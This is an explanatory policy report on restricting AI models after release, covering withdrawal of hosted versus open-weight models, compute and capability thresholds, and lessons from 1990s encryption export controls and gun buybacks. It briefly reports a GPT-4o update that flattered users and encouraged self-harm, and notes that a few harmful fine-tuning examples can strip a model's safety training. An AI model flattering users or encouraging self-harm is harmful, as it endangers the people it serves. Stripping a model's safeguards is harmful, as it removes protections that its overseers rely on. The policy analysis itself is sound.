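# Restricting AI systems after release: exemptions for existing models and where capability thresholds are set

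## What does it mean to restrict an AI system that is already in use?

Governments usually regulate a new technology after people have started using it, and then have to decide how to treat existing products. They can grandfather those products, which means exempting anything that existed before a cutoff date from a new rule, permanently or temporarily. Or they can impose a retroactive restriction, which is a rule or order that limits the supply, possession or use of something its maker lawfully released earlier. Governments have faced this choice with chemicals and encryption software, and now face it with artificial intelligence (AI).

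Suppose a company released a language model eight months ago, and thousands of businesses have built products on it. A security researcher now shows that the model can guide an untrained person through an attack on a hospital network. A regulator can exempt the model, because the company broke no rule when it released it, and apply new limits only to its successors. The danger then lasts as long as people keep using the old model. The regulator can instead phase the model out over, say, six months, which gives businesses time to move but lets attackers keep using it in the meantime. Or it can have the model withdrawn, as happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, but that would break whatever customers have built on it.

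Evidence about what an AI system can do often emerges after its release. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how laws should describe the most advanced models, notes that developers may not know all of a model's capabilities even after they have built it. Testing before release helps but has limits. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

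A rule that exempts existing products normally needs a cutoff date to separate them from new ones. US chemicals law uses a list instead. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the Toxic Substances Control Act bars anyone from manufacturing a "new chemical substance" without a licence, and that a substance is new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of chemicals made in the country. The licence requirement therefore depends on whether a chemical is listed, regardless of how hazardous it is.

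An exemption for existing AI models requires a definition of the release date. Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the Union, as defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. But a provider can change an online model every few weeks and keep the name, so a year after the cutoff date, people may be using a model quite unlike the one that was exempted.

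### Who holds the copies

A regulator's options after release depend largely on where the model's weights are. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use freely. For withdrawing a model, it is enough to distinguish hosted models, models on users' devices and open-weight models.

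A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it over the internet through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. The provider therefore controls every copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the provider can do with this control, including monitoring use, limiting how fast a customer sends requests, investigating abuse, revoking access, updating the safeguards and discontinuing the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe an example in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

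Hosting a model does not give the provider complete control over it. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on a small set of new examples. These services can override a hosted model's safeguards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Thieves could also copy the weights, although nobody had publicly documented a confirmed case as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Shutting a model down also does not retrieve anything users have already obtained from it.

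When a model is installed on users' phones, laptops or cars, each device has its own copy. The owner has the file, but the manufacturer normally controls the software that loads it and the channel that delivers updates. A phone maker that found a fault in its built-in assistant could send out an update to replace or disable the model. Phones that stayed offline, or whose owners refused the update, would go on running the old version. The manufacturer's ability to withdraw a model therefore depends on whether devices are online and how well they prevent owners from bypassing the manufacturer's controls.

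Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, copy them and alter them, and nobody keeps a register of the copies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. They contrast this release, which OpenAI could not reverse, with the GPT-4o update, which it could. A developer that finds a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public.

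Many people want open weights because no company can take them away. A clinic can run the model on its own machines and keep patient data in the building. A researcher can repeat an experiment years later on the same model. If all models were hosted, as a regulator might wish, these uses would be lost.

Some developers also offer an open-weight model as a hosted service. Closing the service makes the model harder to use for people who lack the hardware to run it, but does not affect copies already downloaded.

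### What a restriction can target

A "ban" on a model can mean several things, and the AI Act defines two of them for AI systems. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall aims to have the copies that deployers (the organisations using the system) already hold returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. The provider of a hosted model could do any of these on its own systems. The provider of an open-weight model can stop offering downloads but cannot disable copies on other people's computers, so it could not carry out a recall.

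Restrictions can be divided more finely by whether they target new sales, further distribution, possession, use, modified versions, or the services a product depends on. The table gives an example of what an order could still achieve against each target.

| Target | Hosted model | Model on users' devices | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sales | The provider stops accepting new customers | The maker leaves the model out of the next phones it ships | The developer stops selling licences and support; free copies remain |
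| Further distribution | The provider keeps the weights on its own servers | The maker removes the model from its download servers | Hosting sites delete their copies; users can still pass on theirs |
| Possession | The provider deletes the weights | An update erases the file from connected devices | A law can forbid keeping a copy, but inspectors cannot find most holders |
| Use | The provider closes accounts or blocks certain requests | An update disables a feature; offline devices keep it | A court can punish a forbidden use that comes to light |
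| Modified versions | The provider deletes the versions that customers have fine-tuned | The device refuses altered files unless its owner breaks the lock | Hosting sites delete known variants; anyone can make another |
| Supporting services | The provider's cloud supplier cuts off the servers | The maker cuts off online functions; the model itself still runs | Cloud companies refuse to run it; owners of suitable hardware do not need them |

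Some restrictions are still possible after a model's weights have been published, but they vary in effectiveness. Attempts to remove the weights start with the hosting sites. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, deleting them there is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Determined users can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Limits on use are weaker because the developer cannot see what people do with the model. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway.

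The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk from them. If few people own machines that can run such a model, the cloud companies that rent out these machines still have some influence over who runs it. That influence weakens as hardware gets cheaper, and it never extended to small models.

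If a law restricts a named model, somebody also has to decide whether a modified copy is still that model. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a threshold for this. Its final text, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces, treated a fine-tuned version as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Removing safeguards takes far less than that, since a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, according to Tse and colleagues. One skilled team can do this and post the modified model for people without those skills to download.

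### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

A law also has to specify which models it covers. A capability threshold is a specified level of ability at which extra duties or limits begin to apply to a model. Several AI companies have written such thresholds into their own safety policies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's framework rules out releasing a model that reaches the "high" risk level in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological risks, and stops development of a model that reaches "critical".

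A compute threshold is an amount of training computation used as a proxy for capability. It is counted in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also place a model below this threshold in the same category. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

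Regulators use the number of operations in training as a proxy for capability because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and because the number is far easier to establish than capability itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that authorities can measure it early in a model's life and that outsiders can verify it. A developer can estimate it before training starts and so know in advance whether the law will apply. Capability can generally be measured only after a model has been trained, and good tests for general-purpose models are hard to design. Even so, the paper recommends using the number only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

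Computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be inaccurate. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less computation. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, the long first stage of training on a large body of text, once made up 90 to 99% of training computation. Developers now rely heavily on later stages and on methods such as distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and regulatory counts often leave that computation out.

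Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A law that relied on 10²⁶ alone would therefore miss some of the strongest models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. The European Union already uses 10²⁵, but the concern there is that it covers too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, which was based on 2023 technology, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated.

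In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines kept reaching the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete. To avoid this problem, an early draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match the performance of one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Legislators later replaced that clause with a minimum training cost.

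Developers have started to discuss other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before any later training. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

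A compute threshold, though flawed, can take effect before training begins. A capability threshold can take effect once there is a trained model to test, while the weights are still on the developer's machines. After release, the options depend on who holds copies of the model and whether lawmakers are willing to restrict a product that people already use. If lawmakers will probably exempt the model, or if its copies can no longer be controlled, a threshold has to apply before release to be effective. Setting that threshold low holds back some models that would have done no harm, but setting it high may allow the release of a harmful model that nobody can recall.

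## What happened when the US tried to control encryption software that had already spread?

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the 1990s the US government limited the strength of the encryption software that people could export, although stronger programs were already circulating on the internet. The government dropped most of these limits in January 2000. Like open-weight models today, encryption programs had spread in copies that nobody could count or recall.

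### From the munitions list to the internet

Until the end of 1996, exporters of encryption software generally needed a licence from the State Department, under the same regulations as weapons exporters. The US Munitions List also included military tanks, radar systems and body armour, as Judge Richey (1996) notes in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Its entry for cryptography covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information".

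The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. A State Department official told the courts that terrorists, drug smugglers and foreign armed forces could use encryption to hide from US intelligence. Americans could use encryption of any strength inside the country.

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls sending it to two friends. One posted it on Peacenet, an internet provider that political activists all over the world could reach. The other uploaded it to bulletin boards around the country and to a newsgroup on Usenet, an early network of discussion forums. At Zimmermann's request, the second friend marked the Usenet post "US only", but Usenet servers automatically passed posts across borders, so the label could not keep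 the program in the country. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, says that he and a group of volunteer engineers released a second version in September 1992, in ten foreign languages and with much better cryptography.

Federal prosecutors in California investigated Zimmermann for three years. He maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The prosecutors dropped the case on January 11, 1996. In a letter that Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, made public in *News Release* (1996), they said they would not prosecute him over the Usenet posting of June 1991. PGP was more than four years old when the case ended, and although a conviction might have deterred other programmers, it could not have retrieved any copies.

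The regulations also had a large gap, because they did not cover books. In February 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code (the text programmers write) of several encryption programs. The department answered that the book needed no licence from it. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same source code, which the department classified as a munition. Richey found this distinction rational, since Karn conceded that typing or scanning the code from the book took more time and effort than using the disk.

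Supporters of PGP used printed books to get around the export controls. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as *PGP Source Code and Internals*, a book listed in Zimmermann's *Essays on PGP*. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of a later version from legally exported books and put a working program online. The government had foreseen this when it rewrote the rules in December 1996, exempting printed code but reserving the right to restrict printouts that people could easily scan.

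### Key length as a capability threshold

The government did not ban all exports of encryption. For software sold to the general public, it set a limit on the length of the key. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and an attacker who knows no shortcut has to try one key after another until the message becomes readable. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, keys of 40 bits, and 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, keys of 56 bits. The ratio between them is

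2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

A computer that can try every 40-bit key in one hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

Key length worked as a capability threshold because it indicated how much effort it would take to break a product's encryption. It measured capability more directly than training computation does for AI models. Officials could find it in a product's specification, and it did not change after release. It was a reliable measure for well-designed ciphers, but a badly designed cipher could be weak even with a long key.

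The US relaxed its limits on the key length of exported encryption in three steps. Before 1996 the munitions list covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. On December 30, 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved commercial encryption to Commerce Department control. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted plans to build products from which the authorities could recover the keys. At the end of 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed longer keys for certain customers, including banks, health organisations and online merchants. In January 2000 it removed the limit on key length for nearly all non-government customers.

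Meanwhile, researchers and volunteers were searching for keys in public to show how weak the permitted lengths were.

| Date | Key length | Who found the key | Time | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, a researcher in France | 8 days | About 120 workstations and two parallel computers |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley | 3.5 hours | About 250 workstations |
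| June 1997 | 56 bits | DESCHALL, a volunteer project | 96 days | Thousands of computers linked over the internet |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | Electronic Frontier Foundation and distributed.net, a volunteer network | 22 hours 15 minutes | The same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers |

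Doligez had attacked Netscape's exported browser, and the company valued the computing time he used at about $10,000. The times are not strictly comparable, because the ciphers differed and a search can find the key early by luck. But a machine that needs 56 hours to find a 56-bit key would need only about three seconds to find a 40-bit key at the same speed.

A key-length limit was useful to the government only if US intelligence could break the permitted products and most other people could not. As computers became cheaper, more people could break them. By 1997, a student needed only an afternoon to break the 40-bit encryption that US companies could offer foreign customers. Each time the government raised the limit, the new length was already losing its value to buyers. For example, it made 56-bit exports generally available about five months after a civil liberties group had broken a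 56-bit key with a single machine.

### The Clipper chip and key recovery

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed allowing strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed a chip called Clipper for encrypting telephone calls. It used 80-bit keys, far longer than the export limit, but the government would hold a copy of each chip's own key, an arrangement known as key escrow. Two agencies would each keep half of the copy, and investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves.

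Use of the chip was voluntary, and few people outside the government wanted a telephone whose key officials held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the escrow. Each chip sent a data field that investigators needed to identify its key, and the receiving chip checked that field with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try up to 65,536 values until a false field passed, and then talk with full-strength encryption and no usable escrow. Tech Monitor reported that in 1996 a National Research Council committee opposed promoting key escrow aggressively but supported pilot projects.

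The administration then pursued the same aim in software. From 1996, companies that wanted to export 56-bit products had to submit plans for key recovery, a looser form of escrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the government had no power over what encryption Americans used within the US. It used export rules because most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, so the rules could influence the domestic version too.

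Key recovery made American products harder to sell. In 1998 a committee advising the President on exports found that foreign governments and security firms often told customers that all US encryption contained a back door. The committee thought the claim was wrong but blamed it partly on US rules, which required an unrealistic degree of access.

### Did foreign products make the limit pointless?

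Opponents of the controls argued that foreign buyers who could not get strong encryption from an American company would get it elsewhere. If so, the controls reduced American firms' sales without keeping strong encryption from US adversaries. In current AI policy terms, the opponents were arguing that foreign substitutes had reduced the marginal risk of American exports to almost zero.

The Commerce Department and the NSA published a joint study of the market in 1996 that did not fully support either side. US software still dominated world markets, including the encryption market wherever strong encryption was not offered. But customers could not tell how strong a product was, and some chose foreign products because their labels named a strong cipher, even if they were less secure than claimed.

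The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) had more influence on the debate. The council, which advises Congress on science, had assembled a committee of 16 experts from law, intelligence and computer science, led by Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state. The committee concluded that widespread private use of cryptography was inevitable in the long run and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. It recommended allowing exports of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit cipher then in common use, and relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them.

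The most detailed count of substitutes was *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), from George Washington University. The researchers updated a database that a security company had kept since 1993. They asked for information on newsgroups and mailing lists and checked trade magazines and buyers' guides, but found most of the new entries by searching the web. They counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 products used one of five ciphers that the researchers classed as strong, most often Triple DES, which applies DES three times.

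The survey's product count can easily mislead, because only about one in five products was strong by the survey's own definition, and the survey did not measure how many people used any of them. Some of the apparent growth may also have come from better searching. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, supported the research. Hoffman and colleagues did not test whether US policy had caused the growth abroad, and left that question to future work with economic data.

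The survey supported the narrower claim that a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption without American help. A security laboratory that had bought and downloaded foreign products over several years found that, on average, they were comparable in quality to American ones. Baltimore Technologies, a company with roots in Ireland and Britain, sold software that bypassed the 40-bit limit in exported American browsers by rerouting web traffic and encrypting it with 128-bit keys. Its customers included the Bank of England and Visa International.

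The German company Brokat is better evidence that American firms lost business because of the limit. It broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Founded in 1994, it had half of the European market for internet banking software by 1998, according to the President's export advisers. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. The advisers worried that the controls were making American companies lose a much larger market than the one for encryption.

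Officials replied that most countries producing strong encryption were trading partners that generally shared US security concerns, and that a small group of companies still supplied much of the world's cryptography. On this view, a few hundred obscure products mattered less than the few that were widely used.

US export law let regulators make an exception for software that was already available from foreign sources, but the 1996 rules excluded encryption from that exception. Karn argued in court that encryption was already available abroad, and Judge Richey refused to consider the argument. The President had decided that the spread of cryptographic products would harm the country, despite their availability on the internet, and Richey held that judges should not second-guess a foreign policy decision. Opponents of the controls therefore had to persuade Congress or the White House.

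Congress was divided over whether to relax the export controls on encryption. In 1999, one House committee approved a bill to relax them and two others approved it with amendments, but the House armed services and intelligence committees rewrote it to be much more restrictive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The Senate commerce committee approved a separate bill. Neither bill became law. On September 16, 1999, the White House announced that it would loosen the controls itself.

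### The rule of January 2000

The new rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on January 14. Companies could now export encryption with keys of any length to non-government customers, usually after a technical review. They could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. Other sales to governments still needed a licence, and the embargoes on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place.

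The rule's paragraph on "Grandfathering and Upgrades in Key Length" generally let a company sell an already approved product to any non-government customer without another review. The company could also lengthen the keys of a reviewed product if a company officer certified in a letter that nothing else about the cryptography had changed, so it had no reason to keep selling weak versions. These provisions let companies with old products benefit sooner from a looser rule, whereas grandfathering usually protects old products from a stricter one.

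The rule also settled how to treat code that anyone could read online. Commerce Department rules had long excluded most publicly available software, on the principle that an export licence makes little sense for something anyone can already obtain. In 1996 the department had denied that exclusion to encryption software in electronic form. Posting code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, unless the publisher took precautions to keep them out.

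From January 2000, a programmer could post encryption source code without review if nobody had to pay a fee or royalty to sell products made with it. The programmer only had to send the Commerce Department the web address or a copy of the code by the time of posting. People who downloaded the code did not have to file notices, and foreign companies could build products from it without a US review. In 2021 the department dropped the notice requirement for code that uses standard cryptography. The same principle shaped a January 2025 US rule on AI model weights, which did not cover weights that developers had already published.

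### What the courts decided about source code

Karn was one of three Americans who sued over the export rules, arguing that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. The January 2000 rule gave them much of what they wanted before any appeals court had made a lasting decision on whether the controls were constitutional.

Karn lost the first ruling in 1996. Judge Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code on the diskette. He then applied a test that the Supreme Court had developed in a case about a law against burning draft cards. The test allows the government to restrict speech incidentally to pursue an important interest unrelated to the ideas expressed, as long as it restricts no more than it needs to. Richey held that the export rule passed because the government objected to what the software could do, not to the ideas in it.

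An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 without reaching the constitutional question because the Commerce Department had taken over the controls. Two years later, in *Karn v. United States Department of State*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called for a hearing on whether the diskette and the book differed in any way that mattered for producing a working program. The new rule came before the hearing, and Karn agreed to let the court dismiss the case as moot. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn wrote, "For all practical purposes I got everything I wanted."

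Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in February 1995. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel became the first judge to hold that source code is speech under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She later struck down both the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department rules that replaced them.

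On May 6, 1999, an appeals panel upheld the lower court's decision by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. A licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could publish. US courts accept prior restraints only with strict safeguards, and the export rules had few. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. Fletcher emphasised that the holding was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she left open how a court should judge a licensing scheme with firm deadlines and judicial review.

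Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that an academic like Bernstein might use code to communicate, but thought that nearly everyone else who exports it wants to transfer a working tool. In his view the rules were aimed at the tool, so Bernstein could challenge only how they applied to his own work.

The ruling lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, and Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the panel's opinion. The government issued the January 2000 rule before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. A government lawyer assured the court that officials would not enforce several of the rules' provisions against researchers, and in 2003 Patel ended the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.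 According to Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, she said he could return if the government made a concrete threat against him.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. His appeal, *Junger v. Daley*, led to the only surviving appellate ruling on source code. Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, even though it also has a function. But he wrote that national security can outweigh free speech, and that the evidence did not yet show whether it did in this case. He sent the case back to the lower court to consider the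 new export rule.

The cases gave source code some protection under US law but did not settle when security concerns can override it. They also decided nothing about compiled programs, the ones and zeros that computers run directly. A developer claiming that model weights are speech would have to extend the argument to numbers that no programmer wrote and that people cannot read as they read source code.

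### The weak modes that outlived the rule

Because of the export limits, software makers in the 1990s built weak "export-grade" modes into browsers and web servers. A browser and a server agree on a cipher at the start of each connection, so a server had to accept the weak ones to work with foreign customers' browsers. Nobody needed these modes after 2000, but many servers and programs kept them for another fifteen years.

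In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw they named FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick an affected browser into accepting a 512-bit RSA key, the kind used in export-grade modes. RSA is a method for agreeing on a secret at the start of a connection. Its keys have to be much longer than the ones described earlier, because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number instead of trying every key. By 2015 anyone could break a 512-bit RSA key in less than a day with about $100 of rented computing power. Roughly a third of websites with trusted security certificates still accepted the export-grade mode.

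Two months later another team published Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, a different method for agreeing on keys. Many servers shared the same 512-bit number for their export-grade connections. After about a week of computation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. The government had meant the export limits to keep foreigners' messages readable, but they exposed Americans to any attacker who could get between a browser and a website.

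### What the controls may have achieved

The controls had some effect even though PGP was available everywhere. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and in the 1990s that software was mostly American. The Commerce Department and the NSA found in 1996 that the controls might have discouraged US companies from improving the security of general-purpose products. Companies disliked maintaining separate domestic and export versions, so the controls probably held back encryption inside the United States as well. Several more years of unencrypted email would have been valuable to an intelligence agency collecting ordinary traffic in bulk, even if careful targets were already using PGP.

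It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Strong encryption did not become standard soon after January 2000, as it should have if the controls had been the main obstacle. Gmail did not encrypt all its users' connections by default until 2010, and browsers did not load half of all web pages over encrypted connections until around the start of 2017. Cost, slower computers and lack of interest must explain much of this lag. The controls seem to have delayed default encryption by some years while doing little to stop people who went looking for encryption from getting it.

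An AI regulator might accept a similar result if the main worry is casual misuse, but not if it is one competent group planning an attack.

Encryption software also differs from an AI model in whom it protects. It protects the person who runs it, and the government objected that it could no longer read that person's messages. Fletcher observed that secure encryption might let people regain some of the privacy they had lost to electronic communication. Weakening it therefore harmed the user directly, as FREAK and Logjam later did. An AI model that finds security flaws can help its user repair a network or break into someone else's. Restricting such a model may protect people who have never used it, which gives a government a stronger reason to act than it had against PGP.

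Foreign products are also less complete substitutes in AI than they were in encryption. Once a key is too long for anyone to find by trying every possibility, a longer one adds almost no security, so a sound 128-bit product from Dublin was as good as one from California. A more capable AI model can do things that a weaker one cannot, so a foreign model that is a year behind only partly replaces a restricted one.

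Encryption software was also much easier to produce than a leading AI model. A single student wrote Snuffle, and its source code fills fewer than four printed pages, although it leaves out one standard component. Training a leading AI model takes a large data centre, so few organisations can do it and a government can identify most of them beforehand. The government loses that advantage if a developer publishes the weights, because copying them takes no more skill than copying PGP did.

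## When have governments managed to take back a technology already in use?

The US government never tried to collect the copies of PGP that people already had. Governments have tried to take back other products after release, including rifles, mobile network equipment and antivirus software. They did best where they paid owners promptly, or where the product would become less useful without its supplier. Courts have also ordered publishers to remove software and gun designs from their websites, but other people kept sharing copies.

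### Guns

On April 28, 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Less than two weeks later, Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and to buy the banned guns from their owners. Most states ran the buyback from October 1996 to September 1997, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). Every state used the same price list, based on market values. Once the scheme closed, anyone who still had a banned gun risked a heavy fine or prison.

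Owners handed in about 640,000 guns and received about A$304 million. The federal government paid the states another A$57 million to run the scheme. It raised the money through a one-off tax increase that cost the average taxpayer about A$15.

The share of banned guns that the buyback collected is uncertain because several states had never registered rifles and shotguns. In their paper *Australia*, Reuter and Mouzos (2003) give a range of 40% to 80%, and estimate that the buyback removed about a fifth of all guns in the country. In Victoria, which did have a register, owners surrendered about 70% of the registered guns that the new law banned. Police put the share at 90% in Tasmania, where the shooting had happened. It may have been only 50% in New South Wales and Queensland, where the gun lobby was stronger.

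Australia had some advantages in taking back guns. It has no land borders and makes almost no guns for private buyers, so owners could not easily replace those they gave up. In a survey, over 95% of people knew about the new laws and 56% strongly favoured them.

People also handed in weapons under the scheme that had been illegal for years, and federal officials told the states that the federal government would pay for them, although the law did not allow it. The Northern Territory paid more than A$400,000 for 22 aircraft cannon from the Second World War. Auditors found that at least A$7.5 million was spent on weapons and parts the scheme did not cover, and Parliament had to change the law to allow the spending. In Queensland, owners could at first take "inoperable" guns off the register. Two dealers sold a substantial number of these guns, and buyers reassembled them in other states.

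Many owners kept their banned guns. In 2017, twenty years after the buyback closed, a three-month amnesty brought in almost 2,500 semi-automatic and automatic weapons of the kinds targeted since 1996 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2018). The governments had also promised a national gun register in 1996, but it still did not exist in May 2025, according to The Australia Institute's *Australian gun control* (2025).

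Australia's buyback recovered a large share of the banned guns but did not reduce violence by a similar amount. Reuter and Mouzos found only modest effects on violent crime and suicide, which they thought unsurprising because criminals had rarely used the banned types. Australia had no mass shootings in the next five years, but such events are so rare that this proves little. Criminals could also use other guns. Handguns' share of gun homicides rose from less than a sixth in 1992–93 to half in 2000–01.

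Britain and New Zealand ran similar schemes after mass shootings. Britain collected more than 162,000 handguns in 1997 and paid about £90 million for them. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns in 2019. By February 2020 its police had collected 61,332 newly banned guns or had them modified to comply with the law, according to provisional figures from the Office of the Auditor-General. The NZ Herald reported that compensation was forecast to reach about NZ$120 million, and that administration costs were nearly double the first estimate. The auditors could not tell how well the scheme had worked, because nobody knew how many banned guns there had been.

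Canada also offered to pay, but with much less success. Since May 2020 it has banned about 2,500 types of firearm, including the AR-15 rifle, according to Bronskill (2026), in *CP NewsAlert*. It did not open its buyback to individual owners until January 2026. They declared 67,000 guns, about half of the 136,000 the government had planned to buy, according to *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026), by the gun-control group PolySeSouvient. About 8,600 of those were in Alberta and Saskatchewan, where provincial laws kept the programme from operating, so it could collect at most 58,400 guns, or 43% of the planned number. The government has not published a final count, but Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) gives the share as 41%, citing records.

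PolySeSouvient blames misinformation from the gun lobby and obstruction by the provinces. Canada had also abolished its register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, so police did not know who owned many of the newly banned models. Owners also had a good reason to wait, because gun owners have challenged the ban in the Supreme Court, and in June 2026 the government extended its amnesty for the fourth time, until 90 days after the court rules. An owner who expects the court to strike down the ban can keep the gun until the amnesty ends without risking prosecution.

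The United States tried to ban bump stocks without paying owners for them. A bump stock replaces the part of a rifle that rests against the shoulder. It lets the rifle slide back and forth with the recoil, so that the trigger repeatedly hits the shooter's finger and the gun fires almost as fast as a machine gun. For years the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had told makers that most bump stocks were legal. After a gunman used them in Las Vegas in 2017, the ATF decided that they turned a rifle into a machine gun, which federal law already restricted. Its rule of December 2018 gave owners 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in.

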